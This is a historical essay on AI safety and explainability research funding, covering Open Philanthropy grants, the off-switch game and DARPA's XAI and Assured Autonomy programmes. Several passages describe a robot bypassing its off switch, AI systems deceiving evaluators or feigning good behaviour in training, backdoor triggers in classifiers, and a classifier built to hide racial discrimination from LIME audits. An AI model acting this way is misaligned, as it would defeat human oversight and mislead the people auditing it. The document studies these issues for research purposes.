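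In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the same idea to corrigibility. A robot is considering an action worth U to its human, but does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The human receives these values:

| Robot's choice | She allows the action | She presses the switch |
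|---|---|---|
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that U is 10 and a 30% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she will stop the action whenever U is negative. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. MIRI's earlier attempts to adjust the agent's score had at best made the agent indifferent to the switch.

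Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If she instead chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot will still defer to her unless she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. If the robot is more confident and gives only a 1% chance to U being −20, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

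This is sometimes what people would want. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult in the same way. The paper gives a formula for this trade-off when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice. π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the rate at which it rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If she decided by tossing a coin, π′ would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

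Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The game is also limited in that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A real robot might disable its switch, find out more by other means, and only then decide what to do.

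Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised a more basic objection, that programmers can make mistakes in the robot's beliefs. In the example, if they wrongly gave zero probability to U being −20, the robot would see no benefit in waiting. Carey wanted obedience to depend on something simpler, such as one small verified module working correctly, which is similar to the monitors the Air Force researchers had proposed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human and the robot have the same information, and proves that the robot may then have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might have seen a reassuring test result that the human has not, and expect her to stop a useful action.

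"The Off-Switch Game" (2016) acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the NSF. The NSF's support came through a career award and a graduate fellowship, which fund work in many sciences and were not designed for AI safety in particular. The NSF therefore did not have to adopt the researchers' view of AI risk to fund their work.

### A grant despite the reviews

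Open Philanthropy was much less convinced by MIRI, whose main research programme, agent foundations, was the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five of MIRI's recent results. Four concerned *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, if nobody has calculated a distant digit of π, a sensible probability that it is a 7 is 1 in 10. The fifth was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

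Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

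MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If it was right, the reviews were weak evidence against its work. But the prediction also made it hard for any outside review to count against MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The staff thought their assessment could be wrong, and that if it was, few traditional funders would step in. They also valued MIRI's early writing on value alignment and its unusual pessimism, which they thought made MIRI well suited to finding faults in standard approaches. A proposal with these reviews would probably have failed at the NSF, where the judgement of established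 scientists carries more weight.

Open Philanthropy changed its mind about how much to give MIRI sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A main reason it gave was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty by one outstanding machine learning researcher. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had a better case that the research might prove extremely valuable. It was also less worried about how a large grant would look, because by then it had made several others in the field. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years.

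### The seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that worked mostly on making AI more capable. The grant was more than four times the combined value of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley and MIRI. As part of the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other member.

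Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on safety. They thought a presence inside the laboratory might encourage alignment research there and make it more respectable elsewhere. They also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

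Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. He argued that if the money mattered so little, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, which he took to be Open Philanthropy's endorsement. In the comments he added that if the money did matter, the grant would help expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

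Readers replied that the billion dollars had only been pledged, and that the grant might be a trial before a larger commitment. Neither point resolves Hoffman's second worry. To answer it, Open Philanthropy has to argue that OpenAI was going to matter anyway and was better with a safety advocate on its board. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, as the company's language models soon showed. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether the board seat changed anything, because they cannot know what the board would have done without Karnofsky.

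### Fellowships and a think tank

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to support individual doctoral students through a fellowship. It gave fellows a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable, and brought them together once or twice a year. The fellowship offered $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees for up to five years (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The figures below come from *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* and similar Open Philanthropy announcements for 2018, 2020 and 2021.

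| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | $1,840,000 |

In the first class, Noam Brown had built a program that beat top professionals at poker, Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn without exceeding physical limits, and Aditi Raghunathan worked on systems that were provably reliable and fair. None of the seven biographies in the announcement mentions alignment. In 2022, seven of the eleven biographies describe some form of aligning AI with people, and the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. The change in the biographies may reflect what students had come to care about, what the selectors were looking for, or which words applicants had learned to use.

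Open Philanthropy's largest grant of the period was for policy: $55 million over five years, committed in January 2019, to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Georgetown called CSET the largest American centre for AI and policy. Its head was Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Others on the founding team came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

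According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder's staff thought that national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority. A country can be ahead in AI and still suffer an accident with it, or enter an arms race that makes everyone less safe. The staff hoped that better advice would make officials more alert to these dangers. They also saw a risk that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought CSET's total to $101.92 million.

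Open Philanthropy's closest link with government before 2023 was an attempt to inform it. Matheny understood how agencies fund research, but his centre's job was to analyse policy, not to help run federal research programmes.

Large multi-year awards make yearly totals a poor guide to spending. Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $55 million in 2019, but the money had to last five years. The AI grants were also a modest part of Open Philanthropy's budget. Karnofsky told an Open Philanthropy event in June 2017 that the organization had recommended more than $100 million across all causes in 2016, of which the Berkeley and MIRI grants made up about 6% at most. Even with the CSET grant, it gave less to AI each year than to global health or scientific research.

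### From agent theory to deep learning

Russell's and MIRI's research used idealised agents with explicit beliefs and goals. The off-switch game, for instance, assumes that designers can give the robot a suitable belief about U. The designers of a neural network choose its structure, training data and training signal, but do not write down its beliefs or goals. Whatever the network learns is spread over its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them.

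Before large language models existed, Open Philanthropy's advisers already preferred research on machine learning. In June 2016 Karnofsky updated his essay with a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described possible accidents in terms of the machine learning of the time. Its six authors included all four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI that year: Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. MIRI itself had begun a second research programme on machine learning in May.

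Events then strengthened their case. *Timeline of AI safety* records OpenAI's release of the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and three new or growing safety organisations in 2021. Two of these, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, had founders from OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano. Researchers could now test some alignment ideas on existing systems.

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy opened a competition of its own, which accepted only work on deep learning. The Future of Life Institute had spent about 2% of its 2015 awards on projects mainly about that subject. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects of up to two years. Its authors were worried about AI systems that gain undesirable objectives and pursue power, so that people lose most or all of their influence over the future. They focused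 on training in which people reward a network for good behaviour, and described four ways it could fail:

- *Inadequate human feedback.* People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour. A manager who cannot read code, for example, may reward a program that looks good but has a serious flaw.
- *Deceiving human evaluators.* A system with a good understanding of people may learn to produce results that only appear good.
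- *Competent misgeneralization.* A system may behave well in training but pursue the wrong objective elsewhere, with its skills intact. A game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end in training might learn to run right, and ignore the coin when someone moves it.
- *Deceptive misgeneralization.* A system may behave well in training on purpose, so that people will deploy it and it can then pursue its real objective.

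Applicants had to work in one of four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks from AI, including abilities that might appear suddenly as systems grew; improving human feedback on tasks that are hard to judge; interpretability; and truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids false statements, while an honest one accurately reports what it believes, so a system with mistaken beliefs could be honest without being truthful.

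Olah (2021), in *Interpretability*, defined the aim of the third direction as being able to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. He compared a network's parameters to the instructions of a compiled program. He wanted auditors to be able to catch unexpected faults in networks as engineers do in software, by reading the code. He considered testing insufficient because it finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for. His definition does not cover explaining a decision to the person it affects, which is the aim of explainability.

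For example, one part of an image classifier detects wheels and a later part detects cars. The connections between them should be positive towards the bottom of the image and not elsewhere, because that is where a car's wheels are. If researchers could account for every connection in this way, they would understand the whole network. Olah estimated that researchers had understood about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier they had studied most. The largest group of connections anyone had fully worked out had about 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

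Olah acknowledged that networks are hard to interpret, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because a network has more features to represent than neurons. If a neuron for "female" strengthened one for "nurse" and weakened one for "doctor", an auditor would suspect bias. The auditor would be less sure if the "female" neuron also responded to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls. Olah wanted methods that did not assume in advance what a network computes and that could plausibly scale to much larger models.

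Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards to April 2022 and gives their total as $16,604,737, a figure updated in 2025. It lists 24 recipients, all but one at universities. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risk, and one on a topic outside these areas. If the list is complete, the average award was about $692,000, more than four times the average project grant in the 2015 competition.

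### One funder's influence

A funder of this size could shape a small field's beliefs as well as its budget. In the discussion of his 2017 post, Hoffman imagined a newcomer who wants to help with AI safety and sees that Open Philanthropy supports both OpenAI and the other safety organisations, and that none of those organisations has clearly criticised OpenAI. He feared that the newcomer would mistake one funder's opinion for a consensus. Open Philanthropy knew that people treated its grants as signals, and had kept its first grant to MIRI small partly for that reason.

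Several people also appear in more than one role. Olah reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and wrote the interpretability guidelines in 2021. Ruth Fong, a fellow from the 2018 class, won an interpretability award in 2022. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the off-switch paper, won an award for truthful AI, and Michael Wellman, a collaborator in the Berkeley centre, won one for measuring risk. Field-building is supposed to produce careers like these, so the overlap is partly a sign of success, but it also means that many of the people best placed to criticise the funder had received its money or hoped to.

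Karnofsky acknowledged in his 2016 essay that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber", but he did not think this was fatal. His staff had requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, deliberately including likely critics, and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably understated the disagreement.

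Open Philanthropy also funded people it disagreed with, as its grants to MIRI show, and was often reluctant to supply too much of any one organisation's budget. In 2017 it said it was less comfortable with its share of some other safety groups' funding than with its share of OpenAI's. Another private donor, Jaan Tallinn, made grants of $15 million to $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. But Tallinn had helped to found the Future of Life Institute and shared many of Open Philanthropy's concerns, so his money did more to spread the financial risk than to widen the range of opinion.

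The move to deep learning is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy steered the field, because the success of large language models would have attracted researchers anyway. The terms of its 2021 competition are better evidence. Applicants had to explain how their projects would help to avoid the failures described in the call for proposals, or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI leaves people with little or no control over the future. A researcher who wanted to understand neural networks but found that scenario far-fetched would have struggled to answer honestly. DARPA, which had funded research on understandable machine learning since 2017, did not ask the researchers it funded to accept any such scenario.

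## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, or XAI, funded machine learning systems that could explain their behaviour to users. Applicants had to propose how explanations would help a particular kind of user do a particular job, and then test the proposal on people.

David Gunning managed the programme at first, and Matt Turek managed it later. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to a 2021 retrospective by Gunning and three colleagues. The agency published its solicitation on 10 August 2016, the research teams began work in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021.

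### The choice of "explainable"

DARPA's 2016 solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print its steps as an explanation. But those programs were expensive to build and could not handle the complexity of the real world. The machine learning methods that replaced them worked better but formed internal representations that users could not read.

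According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), DARPA chose the term "explainable" rather than "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make AI systems easier to understand through effective explanations. The term also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation. In DARPA's programme, unlike in Olah's interpretability research, even an accurate explanation was a failure if its user could not follow it.

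The intended users were people who depended on AI systems they had not built. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis program and an operator who decides when to use an autonomous vehicle. The agency wanted these users to "appropriately trust" their systems, which could mean trusting them less.

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. If explanations lead her to reject 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the 80 right ones, she gets 90 right. If they only make her more confident, she still gets 80 right.

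### Two jobs and eleven teams

The solicitation set two challenge areas. In data analytics, a system would pick out events of interest from video, text and other data, and an analyst would decide which to pursue. Such systems raise many false alarms and can become less accurate as the data change. In autonomy, a system would learn to control a simulated vehicle through reinforcement learning, and an operator would review its behaviour and decide which missions to give it. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as the choice of a route, not low-level motor control.

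Each development team had to build both an explainable model and an interface for presenting its explanations. DARPA asked for the two together because it expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers. The eleven teams, most of which included several institutions, took quite different approaches:

| Lead organisation | Area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
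| UC Berkeley | Both | Deep networks with explanations chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained system to find what causes its outputs |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs of scenes, tasks and causes, explained through dialogue |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Tools for inspecting the decisions of game-playing agents |
| PARC | Autonomy | Shared terms for discussing a simulated drone's abilities |
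| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning |
| SRI International | Analytics | Answers about images and film, shown with visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Labels for individual neurons, turned into sentences |
| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models |
| Texas A&M University | Analytics | Simple models that mimic deep networks |
| Rutgers University | Analytics | Examples chosen to teach users how a model decides |

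A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent government evaluator. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists Manuela Veloso on the Carnegie Mellon team. She already had a Future of Life Institute grant for robots that explain their actions, though this does not show that the institute's competition influenced DARPA.

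DARPA gave the teams much more money than the Future of Life Institute had given its winners, and attached more conditions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective applicants, gave an expected cost of $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team (Gunning, 2016). The institute's project grants had averaged about $149,000 for the whole project. DARPA ruled out grants and offered contracts and other agreements instead. Teams had to report progress and spending every month, host a site visit at least once a year, and hand over their source code.

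The February 2018 edition of DARPA's annual budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, lists $11.09 million for the programme's first fiscal year, 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.446 million for 2018, $18.83 million for 2019 and a request of $26.05 million for 2020. These four years total about $73.4 million, but about a third of that is the 2020 request, and 2021 is not included.

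### Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA suggested three technical strategies, which it called deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. Teams could combine them or propose something else.

*Deep explanation* means changing or adding to a deep network so that it yields explanations. A common result is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. The Raytheon team used a version called gradient-weighted class activation mapping. An image network contains many feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. If A_k(p) is the strength of pattern k at position p, and y is the network's score for an answer such as "truck", the method calculates:

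w_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A_k(p)

saliency(p) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(p))

The weight w_k measures how much the score for "truck" would rise if pattern k were slightly stronger. Suppose a wheel pattern has a weight of 0.6 and a sky pattern has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the wheel pattern has strength 5 and the sky pattern 0, the saliency is 3. Where the wheel pattern has strength 0 and the sky pattern 5, the weighted sum is −1, and the saliency is 0 because negative sums are set to zero. The map therefore highlights the wheels and leaves the sky blank. It shows the analyst where the evidence is, but not whether the wheels' shape, their colour or the mud on them mattered.

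Other teams worked on explanations in words. The Berkeley team, for example, trained networks to produce explanations as well as answers. In one example from Gunning's 2017 slides, the explanation for labelling a bird a downy woodpecker is that it is black and white and has a red spot on its crown.

*Interpretable models* are models that people can read directly. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues had used to predict strokes. A rule list is a series of if–then statements that a user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. An analyst's list might begin, "If the vehicle is towing a radar, the probability that it belongs to an air defence unit is 88%." The next rule would apply only to vehicles not towing a radar.

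The probabilities come from past cases. If 36 of 40 vehicles towing radars belonged to air defence units, and the method begins by treating every probability as equally likely, its estimate is (36 + 1) ÷ (40 + 2), or 88%. To choose between whole lists, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

P(list) is higher for short lists, which are easier to read. If an extra rule makes a list ten times less probable before the data is considered, the longer list ends up more probable only if it makes the data more than ten times as probable. Rule lists work well when each input is meaningful, like a patient's age or a vehicle's speed, but are much less suited to raw video, in which a single pixel means almost nothing.

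*Model induction* treats the original system as a black box and builds a simpler model of its behaviour. DARPA's example was LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the system's answer to each, and looks for a simple model g that gives similar answers. It chooses the g that minimises:

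L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original system and L measures how much g's answers differ from f's. The weights π make copies close to the original count more, and Ω(g) penalises g's complexity.

For example, a system gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a truck. The probability falls to 30% with the wheels hidden, 85% with the snowy background hidden, and 25% with both hidden. A simple sum fits all four results, starting at 25 points and adding 60 if the wheels are visible and 5 if the snow is. The user learns that the system relied mainly on the wheels. If the snow had added 60 points and the wheels 5, she would have good reason to doubt the system's answer.

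Charles River Analytics developed a more elaborate form of this approach. Its researchers searched a trained system for concepts familiar to users, systematically added or removed them, and built a causal model of how this affected the output.

### Testing explanations on people

A team can measure a model's accuracy automatically, but it can find out whether an explanation helps someone only by trying it on people. For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory and the IHMC team gave the developers a template with four experimental conditions:

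- *Without explanation.* Participants use the new system with its explanations switched off.
- *With explanation.* The system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- *Partial explanation.* The system gives only some of its explanations, so that researchers can tell which features matter.
- *Control.* Participants use an existing state-of-the-art system that cannot explain its answers.

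Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. The control condition, a conventional system, is still necessary because a team might make a model easier to explain by making it less accurate. People could then benefit from the explanations but still do worse than people using the conventional system.

The evaluators measured user satisfaction through ratings of qualities such as completeness and usefulness. They assessed the user's mental model, or understanding of the system, partly by asking people to predict what the system would do in new situations. They measured task performance by how well people did the job the system was meant to support. Appropriate trust meant knowing when to rely on the system and when not to. These measures can diverge, since a fluent but wrong explanation may satisfy a user but still make her performance worse.

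*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's July 2021 briefing on the results, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video. The other 10,800, about 85% of the total, took part without active monitoring, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Many of these unsupervised participants were probably unlike the analysts and operators that DARPA had in mind.

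Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but improving the participants' performance was harder. Turek reported that explanations helped only when the task was difficult enough, and that they were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The second finding is unsurprising, because a person who accepts a correct answer loses nothing by ignoring the explanation. Turek also warned that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. His briefing gives no effect sizes, so the findings are more useful as advice to designers than as estimates of how much explanations help.

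In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition itself. This suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm, including some of its mistakes, rather than relying only on their own medical judgement. Researchers on the Berkeley team let people give written advice to a self-driving system, which improved trust significantly more than explanations alone.

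Explanations could also improve a system's accuracy without involving a user. The Berkeley team's technique, Guided Zoom, checked whether an image classifier was looking in the right place. It compared the evidence behind each likely answer with the evidence the classifier had used for that answer in training, then corrected the prediction if necessary. For example, a classifier might call an aircraft one model because of its tail, although in training it had recognised that model by its engines. Turek gave these results for one standard network:

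| Images | Accuracy without Guided Zoom | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

The gains are modest but consistent. They are good evidence that explanations can contain information about a network's mistakes, since otherwise using them would not have made the network more accurate. They do not show that a person could use the same information.

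The work closest to philanthropic concerns was on poisoned classifiers. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that it behaves normally except when an input contains a trigger, such as a patch of a certain colour, which makes it give the wrong answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, working with a programme of the intelligence agency IARPA, built a tool that helped people find and test possible triggers. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the best automated systems alone. The researchers also found that an approximate trigger was enough, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the weakness. Although an attacker had created the fault in this case, an auditor would face a similar problem with the deceptive systems described in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals.

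### Oregon State and the after-action review

The Oregon State team studied how people could judge whether to let an AI agent act for them. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments with strategy games, over which the researchers gradually changed their minds about what users needed.

In their first experiment, 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack. One group received no explanations, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars that divided the agent's expected score into different kinds of reward, and a fourth saw both. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions, and at the end of a two-hour session they described how they thought the agent worked.

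Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than the saliency maps did, but every group's success varied greatly from one decision to another. No group showed any sign of improving with practice.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that the agent was hard to understand because it had no coherent model of its world. They built another agent that predicted the results of its possible moves several steps ahead, and showed users the resulting tree of possibilities. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw this tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw no predictions. The study was small and relied on counting comments, so its result is suggestive at best.

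The researchers then noticed that participants spent much of their effort working out how to investigate the agent. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In their version, the user says what she thinks should happen next, watches what the agent does, and describes it. She then studies the explanation, says why she thinks the agent acted as it did, and suggests improvements.

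Another experiment compared people who used this review procedure with people who had the same explanations but no procedure. The agent had ten known flaws in its reasoning. Participants using the procedure made 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the others. They also had higher *recall*, the share of the ten flaws that they found, and higher *precision*, the share of their reports that described real flaws. The higher precision matters because people can raise their recall by reporting everything that looks odd.

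Both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the review procedure, not of the explanations. A third group using the review without explanations would have shown how much the explanations added. DARPA was still impressed enough to extend the team's funding by a year, the team's leader, Alan Fern, recalled in AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022).

### Plans that changed

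DARPA originally wanted the psychology team to produce a computational model of explanation, meaning software that could predict how well an explanation would work. Developers could then have tested many designs without recruiting people for each one. The March 2019 budget document still included this plan. But Gunning and Aha's article that summer describes a "naturalistic" model, and its schedule lists only a "final model of explanation". This model is a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, which in turn affects performance and trust. Researchers could use it to decide what to measure, but not to predict how well an explanation would work.

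The plan for shared tests also changed. In 2016 DARPA called the second phase "Comparative Evaluations" and intended every team to work on common problems set by the government evaluator, rather than a separate problem tailored to each project. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were describing problems chosen by the developers as well as the evaluator, and the schedule no longer included the word "comparative". The results in Turek's briefing come from tasks as different as identifying birds and reading chest scans, so they cannot show which of the three strategies worked best. A fair common test might have been impossible, because methods as different as a saliency map for images and a tree of future moves in a game explain different things.

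DARPA had also assumed that there was "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Its presentations illustrated this with a graph that put deep learning at the accurate but hard to explain end and decision trees at the other. The graph was labelled "notional", meaning it did not plot real measurements. Guided Zoom weakened the assumption by using explanations to make a network more accurate, but did not refute it, because the underlying network was as hard to interpret as before.

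### Criticism of explanations after the fact

LIME and many saliency methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they explain a system after it has been trained without making it simpler. Rudin, who had helped develop Bayesian rule lists, became the best-known critic of this approach. She argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original system perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original.

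LIME's use of simple sums illustrates the problem. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability of a truck when the wheels and cab are both visible, but 10% if either or both are hidden. The best-fitting sum, with all four cases counted equally, gives the wheels and the cab 40 points each. A user would conclude that hiding only the wheels lowers the probability by 40 points, when it lowers it by 80. The sum also gives an impossible probability of −10% when both are hidden.

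One reply is that an approximation can still be useful if researchers measure how closely it fits and tell the user. Another is that for images and video there may be no readable model that is accurate enough. Rudin also disputed the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, arguing that for data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. This argument is strong for rule lists in medicine or criminal justice, but weaker for much of DARPA's work, which involved video and game-playing agents. A faithful explanation can also be useless in practice. Dodge and colleagues point out that the Oregon State agent's full search tree was a complete account of each decision, but it was too large for anyone to read.

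A more serious problem is that an explanation may look convincing whatever the system is doing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and found that some saliency methods produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. The Raytheon team's method passed the test, so the finding counts against particular techniques, not saliency maps in general.

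Explanations in words carry a similar risk. A network trained on human descriptions of woodpeckers may generate text about a red spot because those descriptions usually include one, even if the classifier relied on the tree in the background. DARPA had invited such work in its solicitation, which suggested that storytelling techniques might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible but false explanation may be worse than none for an analyst deciding whether to trust a system.

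Someone can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a classifier that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when tested with LIME. LIME's altered copies often look unlike real cases, so the classifier could detect them and switch to a rule that ignored race. Auditors can make the copies more realistic, but the result shows that a method that reveals accidental flaws can still fail on a system designed to hide them.

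DARPA's insistence on testing explanations with people answered some of this criticism well, but few researchers elsewhere did the same. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a literature survey by Ashley Suh and her team, who reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI included evidence from a human study. Any claim that a method makes a system understandable to people needs such a study, though many of the papers may have been about algorithms for other researchers, which do not always need one.

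After a later experiment with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warned that user studies can also mislead, because the usual way of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behaviour can give false results. Suppose an agent rates its best move at 9.9 and another at 9.8. A participant who predicts the second move has understood the agent almost perfectly, but she gets no credit, the same score as someone who predicts a move rated 1. Hamid and colleagues instead used a measure called "Loss in Value" to find out which users the explanations served well and when.

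An explanation can help a person judge a system, but even a faithful, well-tested one cannot guarantee that the system will stay within safe limits. DARPA pursued such guarantees in a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, which it described in its February 2018 budget document as "an outgrowth" of XAI.

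## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, from 2017

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded research on how to show that vehicles controlled partly by machine learning would stay within stated safety limits. Sandeep Neema managed it from its launch in August 2017. DARPA planned four years of research, from 2018 to 2022, on aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles. Engineers had to supply evidence that the vehicle was safe, including when nobody was supervising it, whereas in Explainable AI a person judged whether to rely on a system.

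### Why existing certification did not fit

Engineers usually assure a safety-critical system by following a strict development standard and then testing the finished product. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, these methods assume that a system does not learn after deployment. If it does, it may stop behaving as it did in the tests.

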